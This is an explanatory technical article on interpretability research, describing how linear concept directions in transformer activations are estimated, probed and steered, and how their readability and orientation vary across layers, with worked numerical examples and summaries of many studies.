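# Which layers of a neural network carry stable, interpretable linear directions

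## What a linear direction is and what it means for one to be stable

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which represents the input as a long list of numbers. A linear direction is a fixed direction in the space of those lists along which one property of the input varies, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a statement is true. Researchers measure the property by how far the network's internal state lies along the direction, and they shift the state along it to change the network's output. How well either works depends on the layer. A property may have a clear direction halfway through the network but only a faint one near the input, and a vector that changes the output when added at one layer may have no effect at another.

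Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models.

### From tokens to activations

A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding matrix. It then passes these vectors through its layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) uses Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

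Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a change and adds it, so that

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the activation that enters a layer and Fₗ stands for everything the layer computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this running sum, the residual stream, the centre of their account of transformers. Because layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels or swamps it. Braun gives this as a reason why a direction might keep its meaning over several layers. It is no guarantee, since every layer is free to write something new on top.

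After the last layer, the unembedding matrix U turns the activation into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's logit is the dot product of the activation with the token's row of U. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model draws the next token from them.

Nothing prevents a researcher from applying U too early. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this at layer l:

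logits = U · norm(hₗ)

where norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies just before its output. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the result is the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything. A later refinement, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction for each layer. Training fitted U to the last layer only, so the plain lens can miss a concept that an earlier layer holds in some other form.

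### Estimating a direction and pushing along it

A concept direction is a unit vector v such that the projection v·h rises with the presence of the concept. The commonest estimate is the difference in means:

v ∝ μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the mean activation on examples with the concept and μ₋ the mean on examples without it. One of Braun's datasets concerns a preference for quick rewards. The model processes the same question twice, once followed by the letter of the impatient answer (10 dollars now) and once by the letter of the patient one (100 dollars in a week). Braun records the activation at that letter after layer 13 and averages the differences over 250 such pairs. Pairing helps because the subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

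The main alternative is a linear probe, usually a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training chooses w and b so that p matches the labels, and w, scaled to length 1, is the direction. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed such probes for image networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. The comparison is apt mainly because fitting a probe doesn't change the network. High accuracy therefore shows what a linear classifier can extract from a layer, but not what the network does with that information.

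Steering is the intervention. While the model runs, the researcher replaces h at a chosen layer by

h + αv

where α sets the strength. The typical length of an activation differs between layers, so the same α is not the same push everywhere. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, for this reason multiplies α by the median length of the activations at the layer.

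A small example in two dimensions shows why the choice of estimate matters. Suppose that truth adds (2, 0) to an activation, that formal wording adds (2, 2) and that informal wording adds (−2, −2). Four kinds of statement then have these activations:

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| True | (4, 2) | (0, −2) |
| False | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (0, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0) and v = (1, 0). This is the direction in which truth moves an activation, but it is a poor classifier. The true statements project to 4 and 0 and the false ones to 2 and −2, so no threshold separates them. The first number minus the second is 2 for every true statement and 0 for every false one, so a logistic probe learns w ∝ (1, −1) and classifies every statement correctly.

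Steering the formal false statement by adding 2v moves its activation from (2, 2) to (4, 2), the activation of a formal true statement. Moving along the probe's direction just far enough to get the probe's reading for "true" leads instead to (3, 1), the activation of a true statement with half the formality. The probe's direction is tilted so that formality doesn't affect the reading, but moving an activation along that tilted direction changes its formality. If this network had a vocabulary of two words, "yes" with the row (1, 0) and "no" with the row (0, 1), the logit lens without its rescaling would give them equal logits before steering. After adding 2v, the logits would be 4 and 2, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.88.

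*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) described this geometry and tested Llama 2 models on simple true and false statements. Difference in means generalised to new datasets about as well as logistic regression, and its directions had more influence on the models' answers.

### When two directions count as similar

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and for unit vectors it is the dot product. A cosine should be judged against its chance level, which is the typical size of the cosine between two random directions. In d dimensions this is about 1/√d. If one of the directions is taken as the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. For d = 4,096 the chance level is about 0.016. Gangloff's two main models have 3,584 and 5,120 dimensions, and the chance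 levels given for them, 0.017 and 0.014, fit the formula. In the two-dimensional example above, the formula gives 0.71, which happens to be the cosine between the probe's direction and the difference in means. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable in a two-dimensional drawing but about 19 times the chance level in a model of width 4,096.

A high-dimensional space also has room for many almost perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can store a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, and that a linear readout can recover them. But random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular too, so finding that two concept directions are almost perpendicular is weak evidence that the model represents the concepts separately.

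The chance level assumes that directions are spread evenly, but the directions of real activations are not. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) sorted activations into five emotions by the nearest class average and got only 24 to 40% right, because one or two axes common to all the data dominated every average. Accuracy passed 90% after they rescaled and decorrelated the activations. Two unrelated concept vectors can both contain such a shared component and so have a cosine far above 1/√d. Gangloff removes this component by subtracting the average over all concepts.

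In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 dimensions) conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, and estimated the direction that separates cases where the developer's instruction wins from cases where the user's does. They used difference in means, logistic regression, and a difference in means corrected for how other features vary together. At their best layers, the three methods classified 81, 92 and 97% of cases correctly. Yet the average cosine between the plain and the corrected difference in means was 0.02, hardly more than chance, and the closest pair reached only 0.30. One layer can therefore have several directions that classify the same concept well, so a statement about "the" direction at a layer has to include the estimation method.

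### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some of the features a network uses are linear directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. There are now counterexamples to the strong form. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

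The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not among the "some". They argue for dropping the general question, because a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. They define a feature as linearly represented at a layer if some linear map of that layer's activations predicts it, over the stated data, with an average error below a stated tolerance. The claim that the model uses this representation is separate, and testing it needs an intervention.

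How accurately a probe can read a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. Probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello told black pieces from white with an accuracy of only 62 to 75%. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead told the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's, although the network and its activations were the same.

The argument seems right, but it makes each result narrow and still leaves the choice of tolerance to the researcher. A sentence such as "middle layers represent concepts linearly" becomes a generalisation over many separate findings. The argument also rules out justifying claims about earlier layers with the mathematical work that explains why linear structure should arise. That work covers only the last layer, and Lee and colleagues object to extending it.

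### Five things that "stable" can mean

A researcher who calls a direction stable or reliable may mean any of five things, each of which needs a different experiment to test: the estimate stays about the same when it is made from different examples, the concept can still be read from the direction on new data, the direction is the same at neighbouring layers, intervening on it changes the model's behaviour, or it represents the same concept in new contexts.

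Resampling is the easiest test of stability to run. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports a typical version, which drops a random fifth of the examples, re-estimates the direction, repeats this 20 times, and averages the cosines between the resulting directions. Braun found that 100 examples were enough for a cosine above 0.9 on most datasets. A high cosine shows only that the data determine the direction. If every true statement in a dataset is also short, each resample will return the direction for length. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which reports cosines close to 1 for directions that track chemical properties, also warns about such confounds.

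Probe accuracy measures how readable a direction is on new data, provided the comparison is fair. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a classifier on only a description of each prompt, without activations, and it predicted the winning instruction 80% of the time. A probe on the activations reached 97%, so the activations account for the 17-point difference. It also matters how new the data are. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses the term "strong decodability" only when a probe still works, without retraining, on inputs altered to change the property itself.

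A direction could rotate slightly at every layer while a new probe trained at each one still scored 95%, so probe accuracy can't show whether neighbouring layers share the same direction. The cosine between directions estimated separately at the two layers measures the rotation. Its floor is about 1/√d, the typical magnitude for random directions in d dimensions. Noise in the estimates sets a practical ceiling. If estimates from two samples of data at one layer have a cosine of only 0.9, a cosine of 0.9 between layers is not evidence of rotation.

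To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding the direction's vector to its activations, then compare the output with that from a random vector of equal length. The result can depend on how the change is measured. When Gangloff steered with the vectors of mathematical concepts, the steered text scored higher on a measure based on those same vectors, but a second language model did not judge it to be more about the concept than unsteered text. A failure to change behaviour may also depend on where the vector is added. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer chosen for its probe accuracy left behaviour unchanged. Probes at later layers showed that the effect faded within a few layers, whereas the effect of steering over a range of layers lasted to the output.

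The hardest requirement is that a direction keep the same meaning across contexts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B and followed it through scripted conversations. They had trained it to withstand an instruction to answer everything with its opposite. Even so, during a conversation about machine consciousness, the model's activations for questions on that topic reversed along the direction, so that factual answers fell at the non-factual end. Activations for basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points of a conversation. Choosing a different layer would not have avoided the reversal, which appeared from about a third of the depth, where the direction first became readable,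 through the later layers. The evidence covers few conversations, and a model with 4 billion parameters showed little of the effect.

A layer can pass one of these tests and fail another. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes text, sound and images, Wang and colleagues read emotion best at the last of 28 layers. Steering towards joy there raised the measured probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random direction did. Steering at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55. They describe the gap as 26-fold, but this overstates the contrast because it compares four layers with one. Steering at a single earlier layer raised the probability by 0.15, with a margin of error that just reached zero. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar split within one layer. At layer 12, the corrected difference in means separated the cases best, but steering with it raised obedience to the developer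 only from 13% to 16%. Steering with an average of four logistic probes raised it to 53%.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of mismatch in image transformers trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the final count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing the activations there did not affect the answer.

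## How well concepts can be read at each depth

Readability is the easiest kind of stability to measure across layers, because a single pass of the data through a model yields activations at every layer, and a researcher can fit a probe to each. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers in this way in *Layer by Layer*, and several later studies respond to their results. They used the output of each layer as an embedding, a single vector that represents a whole text, and scored these embeddings on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Ten of the tasks involve training a simple classifier on the embeddings, for example to detect toxic comments. Others involve clustering articles by subject, ranking candidate texts by relevance, or checking whether sentences that people judge similar in meaning have similar embeddings. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which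 predict the next token, and BERT, which fills in missing tokens.

On nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer performed better than the final layer. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

It is easy for some intermediate layer to beat the final layer, though, because the comparison is between the best of many layers and a single one. If all layers of a 24-layer model were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, an intermediate layer would still score highest 23 times out of 24, and its lead over the final layer would average about two standard deviations of the noise. The real bias is smaller because scores at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together. It can hardly explain a gain of 16%, but it might explain much of a gain of 2%.

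Using the same depth for every task removes most of this bias. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) did this with nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Probes at 60% of the depth beat probes on the final layer in 21 of 24 classification tasks, and in 78% of the 216 combinations of model and task. Depth may not explain all of the improvement, because the probes at 60% also read a different point within the layer, the rescaled activation that enters the feed-forward part.

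The best layer also depends on how a researcher turns a text into one vector. One method prompts the model to express a sentence in a single word and takes the activation at the last token, just before the model produces that word. *ReverseEOL* (2026) compared layers for two methods of this kind in three language models. The last layer was again a poor choice, but the second-to-last was usually the best or close to it. The peak is probably so near the output because the prompt makes the model predict a word that expresses the sentence's meaning.

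Training can further shift the depth where concepts are easiest to read. In *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026), the search model jina-embeddings-v4, whose training objective applies to its final layer, matched queries to documents best with token vectors from that layer, by more than 2.5 points. Two Qwen models built for the same purpose performed best with vectors from 71% and 78% of the way through their layers, though the first model's gain over its final layer was a negligible 0.06 points.

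### The case against the middle

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, dispute the idea that the middle layers are best. They tested whether activations reflect a sentence's meaning or merely its words. Each test item has three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a near copy of the original with a different meaning. In one item, the original describes a motorcycle parked inside a building, and the near copy puts it outside. A layer passes an item if the original and the paraphrase are the closest of the three pairs, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

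When Rizwan and colleagues averaged activations over tokens, the pass rate dipped in the middle layers, and only later layers separated paraphrases from lookalikes more reliably. When they used the last token instead, the pass rate mostly stopped rising in the middle layers.

In their other measurements, the dip occurs at about 40 to 60% of the depth. Probes that identified the current token performed very well in the early layers, worst around the middle, and better again later. MTEB scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose, fell in the middle and recovered, usually peaking in the last few layers, though not consistently in the final one. Clustering and reranking scores showed no such dip.

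| | Skean and colleagues | Rizwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and others | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models |
| Tasks | 32 from MTEB, none of them retrieval | A smaller MTEB set with retrieval, three-sentence tests, token probes |
| Main comparison | Best intermediate layer against the final one | The whole curve across depth |
| Best depth | Often near 50% | Usually the last few layers |

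The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the last layer is often not the best one, and a peak at 85% of the depth would still fit the claim that some intermediate layer beats the last. They disagree about where the peak lies and about whether the layers that compress their input most also represent it best.

The choice of tasks explains part of this disagreement. The studies share at least ten MTEB tasks, but clustering and reranking, which showed no dip, make up another large part of the average that Skean and colleagues report. They also left out retrieval, which seems to favour later layers. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) tested Llama 2 on finding scientific evidence for a claim. Embeddings from layers between 20 and 50% of the depth scored 29, and those from 50 to 85% scored 54. On sentence similarity, the same change raised the score only from 73 to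 75. These embeddings combine the vectors that attention passes between tokens, so they are only indirect evidence about activations. The rest of the disagreement may come from the models, since the two layer-by-layer comparisons have none in common.

A layer can fail the three-sentence test and still carry a linear direction for meaning, because the test measures distances. Suppose activations have one coordinate for meaning and one for wording. A sentence lies at (1, 3), its paraphrase at (1, −3), and a lookalike with a different meaning at (−1, 3). The paraphrase is 6 units from the sentence and the lookalike is only 2, so the layer fails the test. But the first coordinate separates the two meanings perfectly, and a linear probe would find it.

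This does not explain the dip in classification scores, which come from trained linear classifiers. But the dip is probably shallow, since Rizwan and colleagues describe semantic quality across it as nearly constant in their conclusion. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, which used models from the same families, also found that 60% depth, at the edge of the dip, still gave better results than the final layer on most classification tasks. A broad readable region that begins before the middle and often improves after it fits the evidence better than a peak at 50% depth.

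### Concepts differ in where they peak

MTEB scores average over many kinds of information. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) looked at 58 properties of words separately, in ten models. The properties included how often a word occurs, how concrete it is, how pleasant people find it, and how strongly they associate it with touch or smell. Most of the values came from human ratings or from experiments on how quickly people recognise words. At every layer, a linear probe predicted each property from the word's activation and was scored by R², the share of the variation between words that it explained.

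A probe with thousands of inputs can fit noise, so Tikhomirova and Wulff also trained one on shuffled values. Their main measure, selectivity, is the true R² minus the shuffled R². To locate a property, they computed a centre of mass,

centre = Σ (l/L)·sₗ / Σ sₗ

where L is the number of layers and sₗ is the selectivity at layer l minus the lowest selectivity at any layer. The centre is the average relative depth, weighted by how readable the property is at each layer.

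Word frequency and similar lexical properties had earlier centres than emotional, social and sensory properties. The order of the centres was similar across models, with a rank correlation above 0.30 between any two models and above 0.70 for some pairs of models of the same type. These figures come from activations averaged over 50 natural sentences per word.

Selectivity differs between layers, but not sharply. When the models processed words in context, it stayed at 80 to 90% of its peak through large parts of the network. When they processed each word alone, the peaks were more pronounced and came in later layers. The extraction method affected the profiles about as much as the model did.

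Using selectivity as the measure also affects which layers look best. A probe trained on shuffled values predicts new words worse than a constant guess would, so its R² is negative, here between −0.01 and −0.58. Subtracting this negative R² raises the selectivity score, especially at the layers where the probe overfits most. This may explain why the last fifth of layers in BERT-like models, which process the whole text at once, contains 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by plain R². For models that predict the next token, the share is below 1% on either measure, so there is much stronger evidence that their last layers are poor places to read word properties.

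Prompt categories also become readable at different depths. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained probes on four models to recognise 16 categories in 215 prompts. Spatial navigation and logical reasoning became readable earlier than some other categories, but the exact order depended on how Bouwens scaled the activations before training. The order under the default scaling had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the order from unscaled activations, and 0.10 with the order from activations scaled to equal length. Bouwens therefore reports only broad early, middle and late phases.

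Some concepts become readable early because particular words signal them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced probe scores to interpretable features. Two features in the first layer carried most of the signal for toxicity, and the probe's score remained predictable from there on. The features behind sentiment lay mainly in the first eleven layers. Truthfulness had no comparable early signal and depended on a sparse set of features in the middle layers.

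Other properties are easiest to read at the last layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether an answer would be correct most accurately in the middle of the network, while a probe that distinguished refusals from wrong answers improved all the way to the last layer. This is probably because a refusal is a property of the text that the model is about to write.

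Even for one concept, the best layer can change with the dataset. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers to science questions. The best layer was about the 15th from the end for a difficult set of questions and the 13th for an easier set from the same collection. The probes covered only the last 16 layers, so the best layer for the difficult set may be earlier.

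### What the words alone give away

A probe can succeed in the first layers because the input's words alone reveal the answer. Gangloff measured how much this matters for mathematical concepts such as group, ring and metric space. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept, and Gangloff scored each text by its projection on the concept's direction. He then computed the AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a random text about the concept scores higher than a random text about something else, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the AUC averaged over concepts for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers.

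| Layer | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 24 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 27 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

In the last-token column, a concept appears to emerge with depth. At the embeddings, the last token's vector depends only on that token, which may be just a full stop, so separation is at chance. Separation rises over the first quarter of the network as attention brings in the earlier tokens, then levels off near 0.75 and falls at the end.

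The column of averages uses the same texts and model, but there the concept can already be read from the embeddings, before the first layer. The average of the embeddings reflects which words a text contains but not their order or context, and for mathematical texts that is nearly enough to identify the concept. The later layers add at most 0.05, and the last one scores slightly below the embeddings. Gangloff also built concept vectors without a neural network, using weighted counts of words and word pairs (TF-IDF). These reached 0.98, higher than any layer of the four models tested.

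To test whether the layers contain anything that the word counts miss, Gangloff sorted the texts into narrow bins by word-count score and measured separation within each bin. On the plateau, averaged activations still reached 0.76 to 0.80 and last-token activations 0.59 to 0.64, so the activations are not just a copy of the word counts. But the small differences in word-count score that remained within the bins separated the texts even better, at 0.86.

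Other probing results have the same confound. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports 87% accuracy for four concepts from averaged embeddings in Llama-3-8B, before any layer has run. Averaging embeddings worked for a few sentences but failed on longer contexts, which required the model's own computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses probes to sort questions into six levels of cognitive complexity, from recalling facts to creating something new. TF-IDF alone classified 73% of questions correctly, against 17% by chance, which accounts for the probes' above-chance accuracy in the first layers.

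A probe's accuracy at a layer means little unless it is compared with the accuracy achievable from the words alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires the probe to beat TF-IDF by at least 10 percentage points in one of its tests, on moral judgments that depend on how words combine.

Probes can be tested more strictly on requests with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probes got 94% completely right and a word-count classifier got 83%. On 220 deceptively worded requests, the probes got 60% and the classifier 39%. The probes were less accurate than the ordinary test suggested, but their lead over the classifier doubled from 11 points to 22.

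### When every layer scores near the ceiling

A task that is too easy produces high scores at almost every depth. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) trained probes to tell four types of sentence construction apart. Accuracy was near the chance level of 25% at layer 1, jumped above 90% at layer 2 and stayed there through layer 12. These scores show that the information becomes readable at layer 2, but they give little indication of which layer from 2 to 12 is best.

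In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found an even flatter curve. A linear probe on Qwen3-0.6B separated 200 mathematical problems from 200 factual questions of similar length almost perfectly at all 28 layers. The difference in means alone gave an AUC of about 0.992 at the first layer and 1.000 from about layer 18.

An AUC of 1 means that every mathematical problem scores higher than every factual question. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at 1 if a later layer moves the two groups further apart. Sampling error makes it hard to rank layers whose accuracies are close to 100%. If a probe's true accuracy is 99%, its measured accuracy on 400 examples has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The best accuracy in the study, 99.75%, corresponds to one error in 400, and 99% corresponds to four, so another sample of questions could easily reverse the order of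 two such layers.

In this dataset, the best layer depends on how the direction is estimated. The difference in means worked best at layer 18, while the direction of a trained probe worked best at layer 12, with the same accuracy. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.99 at the first layer but fell to roughly 0.75 near layer 15, where both classified almost perfectly. Near-perfect accuracy therefore does not identify a unique direction or layer.

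Word choice probably explains much of the flatness. TF-IDF reached an AUC of 0.991 and an accuracy of 96%. It misclassified only 16 of the 400 texts, and only these can be used to test whether a layer contains more than the vocabulary. The probes got nearly all of them right. But mathematical problems and trivia questions differ in many ways besides the reasoning they require, so Nabi claims only that the direction separates these two sets of questions.

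Scores on harder tasks are below the ceiling, but they can still vary too little across layers for the peak to be meaningful. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested directions for truthfulness, sentiment and a set of factual questions in three models. For each concept and model, it compared a layer chosen beforehand with the best layer from a full sweep. The largest difference in AUC was 0.006, and the confidence intervals overlapped in every comparison. On the factual questions, two of the models stayed within 0.01 of their maximum from 38% of the depth onward.

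Gangloff tested the peak by repeating the search for the best layer on 30 random halves of the texts. In a 64-layer model, layer 24 was best in ten searches and layer 60 was best in the other twenty.

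## How far a concept's direction turns from layer to layer

In Gangloff's 64-layer model, the scores sometimes favoured layer 24 and sometimes layer 60, but they don't show whether the concept vectors at the two layers point the same way. If the vectors point in different directions, a probe fitted at layer 24 may be useless at layer 60, and a steering vector from one layer may have a different effect at the other.

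### What makes a direction turn

Researchers usually use the same texts at every layer to measure how far a concept's direction rotates. The cosine between two layers' directions is meaningful in a transformer because all layers share one residual stream.

This additive structure also shows where a turn comes from. Let dₗ be the difference in means at layer l, before scaling to length 1. Let gₗ be the average of what the layer writes on texts with the concept minus the average of what it writes on texts without it. Since the layer adds its output to the stream,

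dₗ₊₁ = dₗ + gₗ

If the layer adds the same thing to both kinds of text, gₗ is zero and nothing changes. If gₗ points along dₗ, the difference gets longer but does not turn. Only the part of gₗ perpendicular to dₗ turns it. When gₗ is entirely perpendicular and half as long as dₗ, the cosine between the old and new directions is 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or 0.89, an angle of 27°. The old difference is still there in full, so a direction can turn a long way without any layer erasing the concept, because later layers add more information about the texts that have it.

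The result also depends on how researchers handle components that all concepts share. When Gangloff subtracted the mean of a single baseline set of texts from each concept's mean, the average cosine between the vectors of different mathematical concepts was 0.68 to 0.84. A comparison between layers would then mostly have reflected what all mathematical texts have in common. Subtracting the average over all concepts instead brought the average cosine to about zero. Some studies also take the absolute value of the cosine, which counts a complete reversal as no change. Instructions to lie can cause such a reversal in the truth direction.

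### How small turns add up

Gangloff tracked the vectors for mathematical concepts through four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A concept's vectors at adjacent layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity decayed over about 10 to 11 layers.

The total change in a direction after several turns of this size depends on how the turns relate to each other. If each layer undid the previous layer's turn, the direction would stay close to where it began. If all the turns were in the same plane and went the same way, their angles would add, and four turns of 27° would take the direction past a right angle, to a cosine of −0.32 with the original. If each turn were in a random direction, it would be almost perpendicular to all earlier turns, because the space has thousands of dimensions. The cosines would then multiply, giving a cosine with the original direction of 0.89⁴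 = 0.63 after four turns and 0.31 after ten.

The measurements are fairly consistent with each layer turning the direction independently. Gangloff found cosines of 0.87 to 0.96 between adjacent layers, depending on the model. Raising these to the fourth power predicts 0.57 to 0.85 at a distance of four layers, where Gangloff measured 0.58 to 0.79. If "decayed" has its usual meaning for an exponential, a fall to 1/e, or about 0.37, then independent turns with a cosine of 0.89 per layer would take 8.6 layers to decay. The measured decay took 10 to 11 layers, so the directions may retain slightly more of their original orientation than independence implies.

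This drift has little to do with the concepts. Gangloff repeated the measurement with 20 pseudo-concepts, each made of 90 texts picked at random from the whole collection. Their vectors represent no concept, yet they turned at the same rate. The network seems to transform any difference between two sets of texts this way. A cosine of 0.89 between adjacent layers is therefore no evidence that the model specifically preserves a particular concept.

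In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found that directions turned much faster. They built directions for risk-taking in four chat models with 28 to 34 layers, using nine methods. Some methods contrasted instructions to take or avoid risk in a card or balloon game, others contrasted the model's own bold and cautious choices, and others used descriptions of personalities. Most took the difference in means at the last token of the prompt. The absolute cosine between a direction at one layer and the same direction computed two layers away was about 0.5. At eight layers apart, roughly a quarter of the models' depth, it was close to the level of random vectors.

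| Layers apart | Prediction: independent turns of 27° | Prediction: turns of 27° in one plane | Measured for mathematical concepts | Measured for risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.90 | – |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.58 | – | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −0.32 | 0.58 to 0.79 | – |
| 8 | 0.39 | −0.80 | – | near chance |

The risk-taking directions also behave as if their turns were independent, but they turn more at each layer. A cosine of 0.5 after two layers implies about 0.71 per layer, which multiplies out to 0.06 over eight layers.

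Directions from one method turned more slowly than the others, and still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with each other 14 to 16 layers apart. For this method, Kocielnik and colleagues had the model write responses in a risk-seeking or cautious persona and averaged the activations over those responses, instead of reading them at the end of the prompt. The other directions may have turned faster because the model prepares the start of its reply at the last token of a chat prompt, and successive layers may write quite different things there. Averaging over many tokens of a response cancels much of what is specific to one position. This explanation is incomplete, because Gangloff also used single tokens, at the ends of finished texts, and found slow drift. The two studies also differ in their models, concepts and prompts, and only a comparison of token positions within one model could separate these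 causes.

### The coordinates turn, but the arrangement mostly stays

Gangloff computed the cosine between every pair of concept vectors at one layer, did the same at another layer, and correlated the two sets of cosines. The correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 from about a quarter of the depth to the second-to-last layer, the range in which the model separates the concepts best. The relations between concepts are therefore largely preserved across these layers, which would not happen if each vector turned in its own way.

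A rotation of the whole space would produce exactly this pattern. Suppose that at one layer concept A has the vector (1, 0) and concept B has (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. If later layers rotate everything by 90°, A becomes (0, 1) and B becomes (−0.6, 0.8). Each vector is now perpendicular to its original direction, and a probe along (1, 0) gives 0 for A, but the cosine between A and B is still 0.8. The cosine doesn't change because an orthogonal map Q (a rotation or reflection) preserves dot products: (Qv)·(Qw) = v·w.

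Gangloff then looked for such a map directly by fitting one orthogonal map for each pair of layers on 75% of the concepts and using it to predict the vectors of the other 25%. The held-out concepts are needed because a map this flexible could fit its training vectors even if the concepts all turned differently.

| Distance | Cosine if the vector had not changed | Cosine with the shared map |
|---|---|---|
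| Adjacent layers | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Four layers | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.91 |

Judging by the ends of these ranges, the map roughly halves the gap between the cosines and 1. Much of the drift is therefore a turn shared by all the concepts, and the rest is either specific to each concept or noise in the estimates. Gangloff also found that the directions turn unevenly across layers. They stay more alike within each of three groups of layers, with boundaries at roughly 25% and 70% of the depth.

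Gangloff cautions that he used the same texts at every layer, so a chance peculiarity of the texts about groups, for example, affects the vector for "group" at all layers alike. This shared noise can make the arrangement look more stable than it is, and it can also help the fitted map. He also cautions that the vectors are not very precise, which limits the cosine any single concept can show. Their split-half reliability, which measures how well the vectors from two halves of a concept's texts agree, was only about 0.70 in the middle layers. The measured cosine between adjacent layers was higher, at 0.88 to 0.90, which is possible only because both layers' estimates contain much of the same noise. Using one half of the texts at the first layer and the other half at the second would avoid this problem.

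The arrangement that stays fixed may also be fairly superficial. Gangloff compared the concept vectors with a graph of mathematical definitions, in which a group is a kind of monoid and a field a kind of ring. Concepts that were closer in the graph had more similar vectors. But weighted word counts of the same texts showed the same pattern, and the pattern in the vectors disappeared once he removed what the word counts explained. Some of the constancy across layers may therefore come from the vocabulary of the texts, which is the same for every layer.

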